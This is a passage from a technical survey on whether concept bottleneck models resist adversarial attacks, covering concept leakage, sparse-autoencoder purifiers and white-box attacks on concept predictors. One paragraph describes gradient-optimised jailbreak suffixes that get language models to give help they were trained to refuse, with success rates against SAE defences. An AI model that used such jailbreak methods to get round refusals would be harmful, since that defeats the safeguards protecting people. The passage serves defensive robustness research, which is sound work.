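The plain CBM loses up to 12.6 points of accuracy when the concept list gets worse, though part of this may come from a change in training, because the last three rows use the label-free method. The CEM stays within two points of 85% whatever the concepts are. That suits a designer who wants accuracy, but it is a bad sign in a defence. If a poor list works almost as well as the right concepts, the label head must be getting much of its information from elsewhere in the vectors.

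The researchers confirmed that the embeddings contain such information. They tested the CEM trained on the annotators' list, using robots whose foot shape no concept described. A simple classifier given only the embeddings could tell pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. A detail that none of the concepts described had therefore passed through the concept layer, and an attacker's changes might pass through it too.

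### Choosing concepts for stability

A designer with many candidate concepts can also select those whose scores vary least when the picture changes. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tests three CLIP-based CBMs on corrupted pictures, with no attacker involved. Corruption barely changed the direction of a picture's CLIP vector but almost completely reordered the concepts by score, so the model's top concepts could be entirely different.

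The researchers then measured how far each concept's score shifted under corruption, dropped the least stable concepts and retrained the label head. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Randomly selecting the same number of concepts brought no such gain. A defender could apply the same procedure to pictures altered by PGD, but would still need to test the retrained model with a fresh attack, because an attacker would target the remaining concepts.

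### A bypass restores accuracy and gives the attacker a way round

The quickest cure for an incomplete list is a bypass. The label head then computes its answer from the concept scores and from some unrestricted description ψ(x) of the picture:

label = h(g(x), ψ(x))

Espinosa Zarlenga measured the effect on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM labelled 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model that used the same 22 concepts plus 500 numbers with no assigned meaning labelled 73.3% correctly. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

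Espinosa Zarlenga calls this kind of leakage benign if the extra numbers supply what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in its own place. To encourage this, training adds a second loss that penalises wrong labels when all the concepts are set to their true values. The label head then learns to rely on the concepts where they help. The hybrid model's accuracy rose when a person corrected its concepts. On average, it shared 4.31 of its five most important inputs for each species with the independent CBM, compared with 4.45 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points.

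This is a good argument for a model that a birdwatcher will correct by hand. The alternative explains its decisions no better, since its concepts are just as incomplete, and it gets half the birds wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga did not set out to show that the argument applies to defence, and it does not, because an attacker can leave the concepts alone and change only the extra numbers.

Suppose the concepts favour the correct species by 1.5, and the label head gives each of the 500 extra numbers a weight of 0.05, positive or negative. None of these weights would appear among the five largest. An attacker who shifts each extra number by 0.1 in the harmful direction changes the result by 500 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.5, which is enough to flip the label. Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to faint noise for the same reason, because many small effects add up. The concept scores still describe the bird correctly,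 even though the predicted species is wrong.

Other designs add more concepts to recover the lost accuracy. Res-CBM starts with the unrestricted connection that bypasses the concepts in a post-hoc bottleneck, and approximates it by adding new concepts one at a time. It averaged 83.39% accuracy in Gong and colleagues' comparison on eleven datasets, four points below the unrestricted classifier. A designer who keeps the bypass can at least measure how much the model depends on it by replacing the numbers it carries with their training-set averages and checking how far accuracy falls.

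A model can have the equivalent of a bypass without anyone having built one. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models on deliberately incomplete lists. One of their tasks was to name the shape of an object in a picture from concepts that reveal little about shape. A standard CBM got 99.9% right. The researchers then added a penalty for anything in a concept's score that its true value does not explain. At the strongest setting accuracy fell to 24.9%, so nearly all of the standard model's success had come from leakage. On CUB, using fewer than half of the attribute groups, the figures were closer together:

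| Model | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.4% |
| Standard CBM | 77.6% |
| CBM with a weak penalty | 78.3% |
| CBM with a medium penalty | 77.4% |
| CBM with a strong penalty | 73.5% |

A designer who drops half the concepts and loses no accuracy should therefore check for leakage. The four-point accuracy gap between the standard CBM and the strictest one is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to missing concepts, although even the strictest model still leaked some information on CUB.

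### Sparse decomposition as a purifier

Writing a picture's feature vector as a sum of a few concept directions resembles the purification methods described earlier, except that it cleans the feature vector rather than the picture. It keeps the part of the vector that named concepts can explain and discards the rest.

Let z be the feature vector and let D be a table whose columns are the concept directions. The purifier looks for weights w, none of them negative, that make Dw close to z while using few concepts. One common way is to minimise:

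‖z − Dw‖₂² + λ · Σ wⱼ

The first term penalises a poor match, and the second pushes small weights to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active concepts. The method then discards the remainder z − Dw and passes Dw to the classifier in place of z. Gong and colleagues instead add one concept at a time, up to a fixed number. They also discard the remainder, so their model has no explicit bypass.

Suppose there are two concepts with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the purifier sets any weight below 0.2 to zero. A clean picture has the feature vector (0.9, 0.1, 0). The best weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the purifier sets the second to zero, so the classifier receives (0.9, 0, 0). An attacker adds (−0.1, 0.3, 0.5), which gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.5). The weights become 0.8 and 0.4, and the classifier receives (0.8, 0.4, 0).

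The 0.5 has gone because neither concept points in that direction. But adding 0.3 to the second concept raised its weight from 0 to 0.4, because the cut-off had hidden the 0.1 that was already there. Setting small weights to zero therefore removes some small changes and magnifies those that cross the cut-off. In this example, adding 0.09 to the second coordinate has no effect, while adding 0.1 raises the concept's weight from 0 to 0.2.

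Whether the purifier saves the label depends on where the attack does its damage. Suppose the classifier computes

first coordinate − second coordinate − 2 × third coordinate

and answers "crow" if the result is positive. Without the purifier, the clean picture scores 0.8 and the attacked one 0.8 − 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the attack succeeds. With the purifier, the attacked picture scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and remains a crow.

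An attacker who knows about the purifier would leave the third coordinate alone. The change (−0.42, 0.42, 0) has the same ℓ2 length as the original attack, about 0.59, and gives the vector (0.48, 0.52, 0). Both nonzero weights are above the cut-off, so the purifier changes nothing. The score is −0.04, so the label flips. The purifier makes the attack harder by limiting the attacker to two of the three directions, but it offers no protection in those two. As with concept scores, a real attacker would have to produce this change through the pixels.

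Real concept dictionaries make this worse, because they contain far more directions than the feature vector has numbers. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 49,152 features on CLIP vectors of 768 numbers. Some combination of so many features can reproduce nearly any vector, attack included, unless the purifier strictly limits how many may be active. In one of these SAEs, each patch of a picture activated between 300 and 700 features.

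A stricter limit also discards more of the clean picture. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) criticises SpLiCE, a well-known method that decomposes CLIP vectors into words, for losing a substantial part of the original information. A purifier has to discard something, but it should remove the attack and keep the picture's content. Gong and colleagues instead select concepts that reproduce CLIP's vectors as closely as possible. When the decomposed vectors replace the originals in CLIP's own classifier, its accuracy on ImageNet changes from 72.90% to 72.89%. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of the patterns attackers exploit also help a classifier, so a purifier that keeps all of the accuracy may have kept those patterns too. Gong and colleagues tested accuracy and readability but did not attack the model.

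A separate mathematical argument also favours sparsity. Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic implies that changing each pixel by up to ε moves a feature with pixel weights aᵢ by at most ε × Σ|aᵢ|. Suppose two features each have weights with an ℓ2 length of 1. If the first has weights of 0.1 on 100 pixels, then Σ|aᵢ| = 10, and an attack with ε = 0.03 can move it by up to 0.3. If the second has weights of 0.5 on only four pixels, the sum is 2 and the same attack can move it by up to 0.06. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses this reasoning to derive guarantees for simple classifiers. In its experiments, sparse features withstood attacks better than dense ones at a similar clean accuracy. But these features are unnamed, and they are sparse in the sense that each depends on few pixels. The guarantees do not apply to SpLiCE or SAEs,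 where "sparse" means that few features are active at once.

### Tests on attacked inputs

Researchers have done very little to test such purifiers directly. A proper test would break the feature vector into named concepts, throw away the rest, classify from what remains and let the attacker optimise against the whole system. The closest experiments each leave out at least one of these steps.

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in design. It splits the activity in one layer of an image classifier into concept tokens, for chosen concepts such as "beard", and free tokens, which capture everything else. For every training picture, one model labels whether each concept is present and another marks where it is. A small network learns to predict both from the layer's activity, and a second network learns to rebuild that activity from the predictions. The free tokens are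 then trained to fill in whatever the rebuilt activity is missing.

Ding and colleagues used the concept scores to detect attacks, reasoning that an attacked picture leaves the model unsure which concepts are present. They measured this uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when a score is 0.5 and falls to zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. In one layer of a classifier of celebrity faces, average entropy was 0.223 for ordinary pictures and 0.379 for attacked ones. They did not test the model as a purifier. The natural test would be to drop the free tokens, through which an attack could bypass the concepts, and classify attacked pictures from the concept tokens alone.

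The reported AUC measures how well entropy separates attacked pictures from ordinary ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked picture ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Dataset and network | Best of six earlier detectors | Concept-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces, vision transformer | 0.901 | 0.974 |
| Celebrity faces, ResNet-18 | 0.896 | 0.940 |
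| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.876 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.828 | 0.869 |

The AUC of 0.869 in the last row is puzzling, because average entropy in the layer that Ding and colleagues used was almost the same for ordinary pictures (0.185) as for attacked ones (0.186). To produce that AUC, entropy would have to vary very little from picture to picture, or the two groups would have to differ in some way that the averages do not show.

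A more serious limitation is that the attack was weak. Ding and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the kind that PGD repeats many times, and the undefended vision transformer still had 70.05% accuracy on the faces. The attack was also not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could add a penalty for uncertain concept scores and look for a change that makes the model confidently wrong.

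Ding and colleagues also used concept scores to find the layers that an attack disturbs most, and retrained those layers on a mix of clean and attacked pictures. On the faces, retraining the first layer of the vision transformer raised accuracy under attack from 70.05% to 87.67%, and retraining all layers raised it to 93.32%. The improvement comes from adversarial training, and the concept scores only help choose where to apply it. Ding and colleagues say they are not proposing a defence.

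Joseph and colleagues removed features to defend CLIP against a visible attack. If somebody writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP tends to label it a tiger. The researchers found SAE features that were more active on pictures with added writing, along with others pointing in similar directions, and set all 495 to zero. Accuracy on three existing collections of such attacks rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. But nobody had designed the attack pictures to avoid the 495 features, and an attacker could still use the other 48,657.

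Only one of these tests, on language models, had the attacker work against an SAE in place. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activity in one layer of a model with the SAE's reconstruction of it. They then attacked the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. The main attack adds 20 tokens to a harmful request and improves them over 500 steps using gradients, here computed through the SAE. Across six models, its median success rate was 55% without the SAE and 19% with it. The success rate of a second attack, which does not use gradients, fell from 19% to 10%.

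Stricter SAEs blocked more attacks, as the purifier argument predicts. The researchers built jailbreaks against one undefended model, where 77.3% succeeded, and tried them on the same model with an SAE added. Only 0.9% succeeded when the SAE had about 11 active features, compared with 21.2% when it had 310. But an SAE in a very early layer made the model comply with 12.2% of harmful requests that had no attack text, so it disturbed the model's ability to refuse.

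There are two reasons for caution about the fall from 55% to 19%. Saiyed and colleagues did not restrict the SAE to named features, and earlier work they cite found that small input changes can manipulate such features. The attack may also have stopped too early, since it was still improving when the main experiment ended. When they ran it with the SAE in place for 1,500 steps instead of 500, the resulting text's success rate against one of the undefended models rose from 24% to 64%.

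Cleaning the feature vector can also work without concepts. *CLIPure* (2025) reports a purifier for CLIP's vectors that kept 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks within the usual ℓ∞ budget, which reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy from 95.2% to 0.0%. On unaltered pictures, the purified model matched CLIP's 95.2%. Later attacks lowered the robust accuracy first reported for DiffPure, so the 88.0% may also fall. Still, anyone who proposes a sparse concept layer as a purifier should compare it with a method like this, to find out whether the named concepts add robustness or only make the cleaned vector easier to read.

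## Finding and closing information leaks in the concept scores

The standard CBM that Almudévar and colleagues tested on object shapes had no built-in bypass, so its information about shape must have reached the label head through the concept scores. This leakage weakens a defence because an attacker may be able to change the label by altering details that none of the concepts describe. A designer therefore needs to know how much information the scores leak and whether the label head uses the leaked information.

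### What counts as a leak

The definitions use mutual information, I(A; B), and entropy, H(A), which is the total uncertainty about A. Suppose four species of bird are equally common and two of them have black wings. The entropy of the species is 2 bits. The true value of "black wing" halves the number of candidates, so it supplies 1 bit.

Now suppose the concept predictor scores "black wing" at 0.91 for every A, 0.97 for every B, and 0.05 for every C and D. Each score is correct when rounded. But the scores also distinguish A from B, though not C from D, so they supply 1.5 bits on average, and the extra half bit is leakage.

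Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate two kinds of leakage. In concept-task leakage (CTL), a concept's score reveals more about the label than the concept's true value does. In interconcept leakage (ICL), the scores of two concepts reveal more about each other than their true values do. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y) )

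ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)) )

Here cᵢ is the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ is its score and y is the label. In the example, CTL for "black wing" is (1.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25.

Interconcept leakage appears if we add the concept "long tail", which is true of B and C, and its predictor gives one score to all long-tailed birds and another to the rest. The true values of "black wing" and "long tail" are unrelated, because half of the black-winged birds have long tails and so do half of the others. But a "black wing" score of 0.97 implies a long tail, and a score of 0.91 implies a short one. The two concepts' scores share 0.5 bits of information, and ICL is 0.5 / √(1.5 × 1), or about 0.41.

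Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the whole concept layer at once. They ask how much the scores add about the label for somebody who already knows every true concept value:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

With only "black wing" on the list, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Adding "long tail" reduces it to zero, because the true concepts now identify the species. But "black wing" still scores differently for A and B, and the label head may still rely on that difference. The true concepts also identify the species in the usual version of CUB, since every species has its own combination of concept values. A designer with a complete list therefore needs the measures for individual concepts.

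### How researchers discovered the leaks

In 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in jointly trained models and mapped the pixels that most affected each concept score. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, the maps showed that a predictor can be accurate even when it relies on features that don't belong to the concept.

Joint training encourages leakage from the concept predictor because leaking can reduce the label loss. Later that year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that sequential training leaks too, in an experiment that Lockhart and colleagues describe. A CBM had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". The researchers removed all images of 3s and 4s, so both concepts were always false. The model should have done no better than chance, but it was right about 69% of the time.

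Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test and got 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones. Their geometric explanation is that a predictor trained to detect a 3 gives every other digit a low score, but these low scores vary. Pictures that look different tend to get different scores, so the label head can learn which low scores go with odd digits, even though the predictor wasn't trained to record whether a digit was odd.

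*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model that labels people as men or women and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Almudévar and colleagues argue from such cases that a CBM does not have a bottleneck in the strict sense. The concept loss penalises a score for failing to predict its concept, but not for containing other information. A score could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

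To test this, they left some properties out of the concept list and trained classifiers to recover them from the concept layer. The table shows what share of the uncertainty about the missing properties the layer removes, beyond what the listed concepts explain. MPI3D and Shapes3D are image datasets of simple objects.

| Model | Horizontal position (MPI3D) | Floor and wall colour (Shapes3D) | Orientation (Shapes3D) | Omitted attributes (CIFAR-10) | Omitted attributes (CUB) |
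|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 45.5% | 42.7% | 19.8% | 3.8% |
| Standard CBM | 28.1% | 18.1% | 20.6% | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 43.2% | 15.8% | 40.9% | 27.2% | 3.9% |
| CBM with a strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% |

On CUB, the standard CBM leaked as much information about the omitted attributes as an ordinary network did. The orientation column also shows a problem for a defender. A fifth of the information about orientation leaked, even though orientation is unrelated to the label in that task and training gave the model no reason to keep it.

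### Testing a trained model

Accuracy does not reveal a leak. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on pictures of simple shapes, and both got nearly every concept and label right. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model still labelled everything correctly, but the other's label accuracy fell to about 33%. The second model's label head had learned to rely on information that the true values do not contain.

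CTL and ICL predict this kind of failure fairly well. Across CBMs trained on CUB with different settings, the accuracy lost in this way had a correlation of 0.72 with CTL and 0.67 with ICL. On photographs of skin lesions, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.41. Both scores stayed close to zero for models with hard concepts and independent training.

An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, trains small networks to predict each concept from the score of another. Almudévar and colleagues suggest it as a substitute when nobody has labelled the omitted properties, because its rank correlation with their own measurements was 0.66 to 0.90 on five datasets. But Parisini and colleagues found that it was well above zero even for hard models, and that repeated runs on the same model gave quite different values. The score may help to rank models, but it can't show that a model is free of leaks.

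Makonnen and colleagues estimate their measure of leakage by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. They take the second classifier's advantage as the size of the leak. The method needs well-calibrated probabilities, and with little data the estimate was sometimes negative, which a real amount of information cannot be. They tested the method mainly on artificial data.

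The easiest test needs no true concept values. The designer rounds the model's own concept scores to yes or no, feeds them back to the label head and checks whether accuracy drops. *Measuring What Matters* applies this test to the robots whose concept labels came from CLIP. Correcting every concept lowered the CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own scores produced a similar drop, although it changed none of the yes-or-no answers. Some loss from rounding is legitimate, because a score of 0.55 also reflects uncertainty about the concept, which can help predict the label, but a large drop is still a strong sign of a leak.

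Correcting concepts is not a reliable way to test for leaks in concept embedding models (CEMs). Parisini and colleagues found CEMs that leaked heavily and still became more accurate when somebody corrected their concepts. A correction only switches between a concept's "absent" and "present" vectors, and the model computes both from the picture, so both can carry leaked information.

### Why a leak helps an attacker

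In the earlier list, where "black wing" is the only concept, suppose the label head separates A from B at a score of 0.94. An attacker with a photograph of an A that scores 0.91 needs to raise the score by just over 0.03 to get the label B. Turning the concept off at the threshold of 0.5 would take a shift of 0.41, nearly fourteen times as much. A person who checked the concepts after the attack would see "black wing" correctly reported as present.

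The ratio overstates the attacker's advantage. A concept predictor first computes an unbounded raw number and then maps it to the range from 0 to 1, which compresses differences near the ends. On the raw scale, the scores 0.91, 0.94 and 0.5 correspond to 2.31, 2.75 and 0. The attacker has to move the raw number by 0.44 to exploit the leak and by 2.31 to turn the concept off, so exploiting the leak takes about one-fifth of the change.

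This is reasoning, not an experimental result, and it depends on what has leaked. If B scores higher because it is a much larger bird, the attacker must make the predictor respond as if the bird were larger, which may be difficult. If B scores higher because of a faint texture in its feathers, a small change to the pixels may be enough. Mutual information is the same in both cases, so a designer cannot judge from a leak's size in bits how easily an attacker can use it.

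No published experiment appears to measure leakage and robust accuracy on the same models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) comes closest, with a test of "locality leakage". For each concept, an attacker can change everything in the input except the part where the concept appears. Locality leakage is the largest resulting change in the concept's score, averaged over the concepts. For example, the score for "black wing" should stay the same if the wing's pixels do. Limiting the size of the attacker's changes gave similar results, up to a point. The test measures how easily the scores change, but not whether the label head's prediction would change.

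To test directly whether leaks help attackers, researchers could train the same CBM with several strengths of Almudévar and colleagues' penalty and attack each version with the same attack budget. If leaks do help, the versions that leak less should lose less accuracy. Attacks succeed more often against jointly trained CBMs, which is consistent with leaks helping attackers, but joint training may change more than leakage. Parisini and colleagues cite work by Lai's group that found leakage can make backdoor attacks easier.

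### Closing the leaks

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four causes: a weak concept loss, scores that can hold more than the concept's value, an incomplete concept list, and a label head too simple for the task. Models with an incomplete list leaked more than models with a complete one in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the true rule linking concepts to labels was too complicated for a linear label head, models leaked more in seven of nine comparisons, because the concept predictor had to compute part of that rule.

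A designer can check for the last two causes before building the full model by training several label heads on the true concept values. If none of them predicts the label well, the concept list is incomplete. If only the complex heads do, a linear label head will make leaks more likely.

Raising λ, the weight of the concept loss in joint training, reduces leakage. Leakage never reached zero in soft models, though, and training became unreliable when λ was above about 10. On one artificial dataset, only three of five runs at such settings exceeded 90% accuracy. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 on the CUB bird dataset, near the bottom of the range from 0.001 to 10 that Parisini and colleagues tried on it.

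**Independent training** fits the label head only on true concept values, all 0 or 1, so it can't learn that 0.91 means A and 0.97 means B. The scores may still contain the leak, but the label head hasn't learned to use it. Choosing independent over sequential training sacrifices little accuracy, since the two were about equally accurate on Koh and colleagues' bird dataset. An attacker can still make many small shifts that add up, because the label head responds smoothly to every score.

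**Hard concepts** are concept scores rounded to 0 or 1, so 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2022, along with an autoregressive version that predicts the concepts in sequence so that each can depend on the earlier ones. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, the autoregressive model classified the MPI3D shapes with 24.2% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the standard CBM, so the rounding had closed the leak. On CUB, its accuracy was 75.5%, two percentage points below the standard CBM.

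Hard concepts can still leak information through the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly reports "black wing" as absent on every raven and present on every crow, a label head trained on its output will learn to tell the two apart. Makonnen and colleagues note that Mahinpei's group also found leakage in hard concepts, though less of it. Parisini and colleagues call hard models leak-free by definition, but they mean hard concepts with independent training, which prevents the label head from learning to use the predictor's mistakes. Rounding also hides the gradient from an attacker, so a hard model can seem more robust than it is.

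Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concepts. Lockhart and colleagues try to preserve this uncertainty while removing the leak by using Monte Carlo dropout. They run the concept predictor many times, switching off random parts of it each time, then round each result and average the rounded results. The table gives label accuracy on two-class tasks, where guessing gets about 50%.

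| Task | Soft | Hard | Hard, averaged over dropout runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept says nothing about the label | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Odd or even digits, without 3s and 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Doubt about the concept reveals the label | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

The method removed the leak in the first two tasks and kept most of the useful uncertainty in the third. But the average is again a graded score, and in the third task an attacker could change the label just by making the predictor less certain. Lockhart and colleagues did not test the model against adversarial inputs.

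**Side channels.** Havasi's group and others add a side channel for information that the concepts lack, so that this information is less likely to leak into the concept scores. This can keep the scores easier to interpret, but an attacker can use the side channel to bypass the concepts. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may come to rely on the side channel so heavily that it becomes an ordinary network.

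Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss, an information penalty, to the usual two. For a yes-or-no concept, it penalises the squared distance between the raw score and a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Every black-winged bird should therefore get the same score, whatever else the picture shows. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.

During training, the method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each raw score. In the earlier example, A and B differ by 1.16 on the raw scale, while "present" and "absent" are 6 apart, so the noise would often blur the difference between A and B. A label head trained with this noise gains little by relying on such fine differences. This should also help against small shifts, but Almudévar and colleagues did not test their models on attacked inputs.

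The penalty worked better on pictures of simple objects than on photographs. It removed all the measured leakage from MPI3D and Shapes3D, but only reduced leakage on CIFAR-10 from 18.5% to 17.6%. It also needs a true value for every concept during training. Concept accuracy on CUB fell slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

### Leakage poisoning

Leaked information is useful only while new pictures resemble the training pictures. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga and others, 2025) describes "leakage poisoning", a failure in which unfamiliar inputs corrupt the leaked information and correcting the concepts then helps much less than it should.

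In a CEM, damage from a bad input can survive a correction. Suppose a photograph is badly blurred and the model misses the black wing. A person corrects the concept, and the model switches to its vector for "black wing present". But it computed that vector from the blurred photograph, so the effects of the blur still reach the label head. In a CBM with a single score per concept, the correction overwrites the score and whatever had leaked into it.

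The remedy in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* is MixCEM, a model that separates the leaked part of each concept's vector from the rest and learns to use it only when the input resembles the training data. An adversarial image may differ from that data as much as a blurred one does, but the attacker chooses how to alter the image. An attacker who knew about MixCEM would look for a change that corrupts the leaked part while keeping the input close enough to the training data for the model to use that part.

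### Can a leak be benign?

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage as a way to keep a model accurate when its concept list is incomplete, as with the hybrid that added 500 unnamed numbers to 22 bird concepts. The formal definition of benign leakage has two conditions. "Sufficiency" requires the leaked part R to carry everything the picture X reveals about the label Y beyond the concepts C, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). "Localisation" requires the information about each concept to stay in the part of the layer that changes when a person corrects that concept. The extra training loss, computed with every concept corrected, worked even on an ordinary network with no concept loss, where the units that stood in for the concepts came to predict them with an average AUC of 0.81.

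Within months, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They prove that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. In their construction, the concept predictor is wrong on a share p of inputs, localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by an amount that depends only on p, about 0.08 bits at p = 1%. Yet correcting the concept can increase the average loss by any amount, because the label head uses the leaked numbers in combination with the concept score, and changing the score can make it use them wrongly.

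They then trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 CUB attributes and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding another loss that penalises each harmful correction lowered that share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. Most of the harm was small, but a person who notices an attack and fixes only the two or three most obvious concepts is making this kind of partial correction.

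Neither side tested against an attacker. Espinosa Zarlenga sets the safety objections aside without trying to refute them, arguing that neural networks in general learn unreliable patterns. This fairly answers the charge that leaky CBMs are worse than ordinary networks, but it doesn't help somebody who chose a bottleneck because ordinary networks are easy to attack.

The sufficiency condition makes matters worse for a defender because it requires the leaked part to keep everything in the picture that helps predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues showed that this includes patterns an attacker can destroy or reverse with a faint change, so a model that met the condition perfectly would have to keep them. A defender would want a narrower condition that allows only information that survives attacks within the budget to leak, but mutual information does not distinguish between robust and fragile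 patterns.

Leakage can still be worth having if the concept list is incomplete. On the 22-concept version of CUB, the hybrid is almost 26 points more accurate than the strict CBM before any attack, and it remains the better model unless an attack within the budget erases that lead. A designer can test this for a particular model by attacking both versions and letting the attacker use the 500 unnamed numbers as well as the concepts.

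## Attacking the concept predictor with full knowledge of the defence

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights of both stages of the CBM, the concept list, the thresholds and the details of any purifier. The best-known white-box attacks on CBMs, by Sinha and colleagues, change the concepts while deliberately preserving the label. They test whether the concept scores are difficult to change, which is one of the defence's three premises. Testing whether the label can be changed requires a different attack, and hard (binary) concepts can make that attack fail even when the model is vulnerable.

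### Changing the concepts while keeping the label

Sinha and colleagues were worried about false explanations. Suppose a CBM grades knee X-rays for arthritis using concepts such as the size of bone spurs. An attacker alters an X-ray slightly so that the model reports large bone spurs but gives the same grade. Because the grade is unchanged, a doctor would have no reason to be suspicious, and the false finding could lead to expensive drugs or even surgery.

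They define three attacks. Erasure pushes the score of a present concept below the threshold, normally 0.5. Introduction pushes the scores of absent concepts above it, and confounding does both at once. All three are versions of one problem:

maximise D(x, x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and label(x + δ) = label(x)

Here δ is the change to the image, ε is the budget, and D is the number of targeted concepts that switch between yes and no. D jumps when a score crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker instead follows the gradient of the scores, plus a term for the label. As in PGD, each step changes every pixel value by the same amount, 0.0001. The attack ends when the label changes, the budget runs out or the attacker reaches the step limit, which is 1,000 for erasure and 5,000 for the other two.

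Sinha and colleagues used 500 random test images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits, the CUB birds and knee X-rays. They skipped images that the model mislabelled. For digits and birds, they also skipped images for which it got 60% or fewer of the concepts right, so the results cover only images that the model handled fairly well before the attack. For erasure, they targeted each concept present in an image and made a separate altered image for each. The table shows the share of targeted concepts that they erased.

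| Training | Digits | Birds (CUB) | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Robust concept learning, joint | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Robust concept learning, hybrid | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Hybrid training, their own compromise, trains only the concept predictor for the first half of training, then both stages together at a lower learning rate. The last two rows are for their defence.

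On CUB, erasure succeeded for 66% of targeted concepts under joint training and 56% under sequential training. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training makes the concept scores depend on patterns that merely correlate with the label, which are easier to attack. But the confounding attack on the X-rays moved the concept values more under sequential training (1.06 on average) than under joint training (0.57).

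Introduction is measured as the number of new false concepts divided by the number originally present. On CUB this was 33% for joint training and 30% for sequential, so a bird with 30 concepts would gain about ten false ones. It reached 114% on the digits, which have only two or three true concepts each. Confounding did the most damage. Of all the concepts a jointly trained bird model reported before or after the attack, only about one in five appeared both times.

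On CUB, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image. That is more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and noise of that size is often visible. Sinha and colleagues also tried larger budgets, and at 0.4 they erased 99% of the targeted concepts in the joint model, but they give no CUB results below 0.2. The listed settings do not quite fit these figures, because a thousand steps of 0.0001 can move a pixel by at most 0.1. Raising the erasure budget from 0.2 to 0.4 should therefore have made no difference. Anyone repeating the experiment will have to work out which settings produced the results.

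### Robust concept learning

The defence that Sinha and colleagues propose, robust concept learning (RCL), is adversarial training aimed at the concepts. Their reasoning is that a dataset has too few examples of each concept. Photographs of black-winged birds do not cover every size, shape and pose, and an attacker can look for images in the gaps. RCL fills the gaps with attacked images. For each batch of training images, it does the following:

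1. Starting from each original image, it takes repeated small steps that increase the concept loss, and keeps the total change within the budget: x̃ ← x̃ + η · sign(∇ L_C(g(x̃), c)), where η is the step size.
2. It computes the label loss and the concept loss on the original images, and then the concept loss on the altered ones, L_adv.
3. It adds the three with chosen weights: γ L_Y + λ L_C + α L_adv.
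4. It updates the model to reduce this sum. In the hybrid version, only the concept predictor changes during the first half of training.

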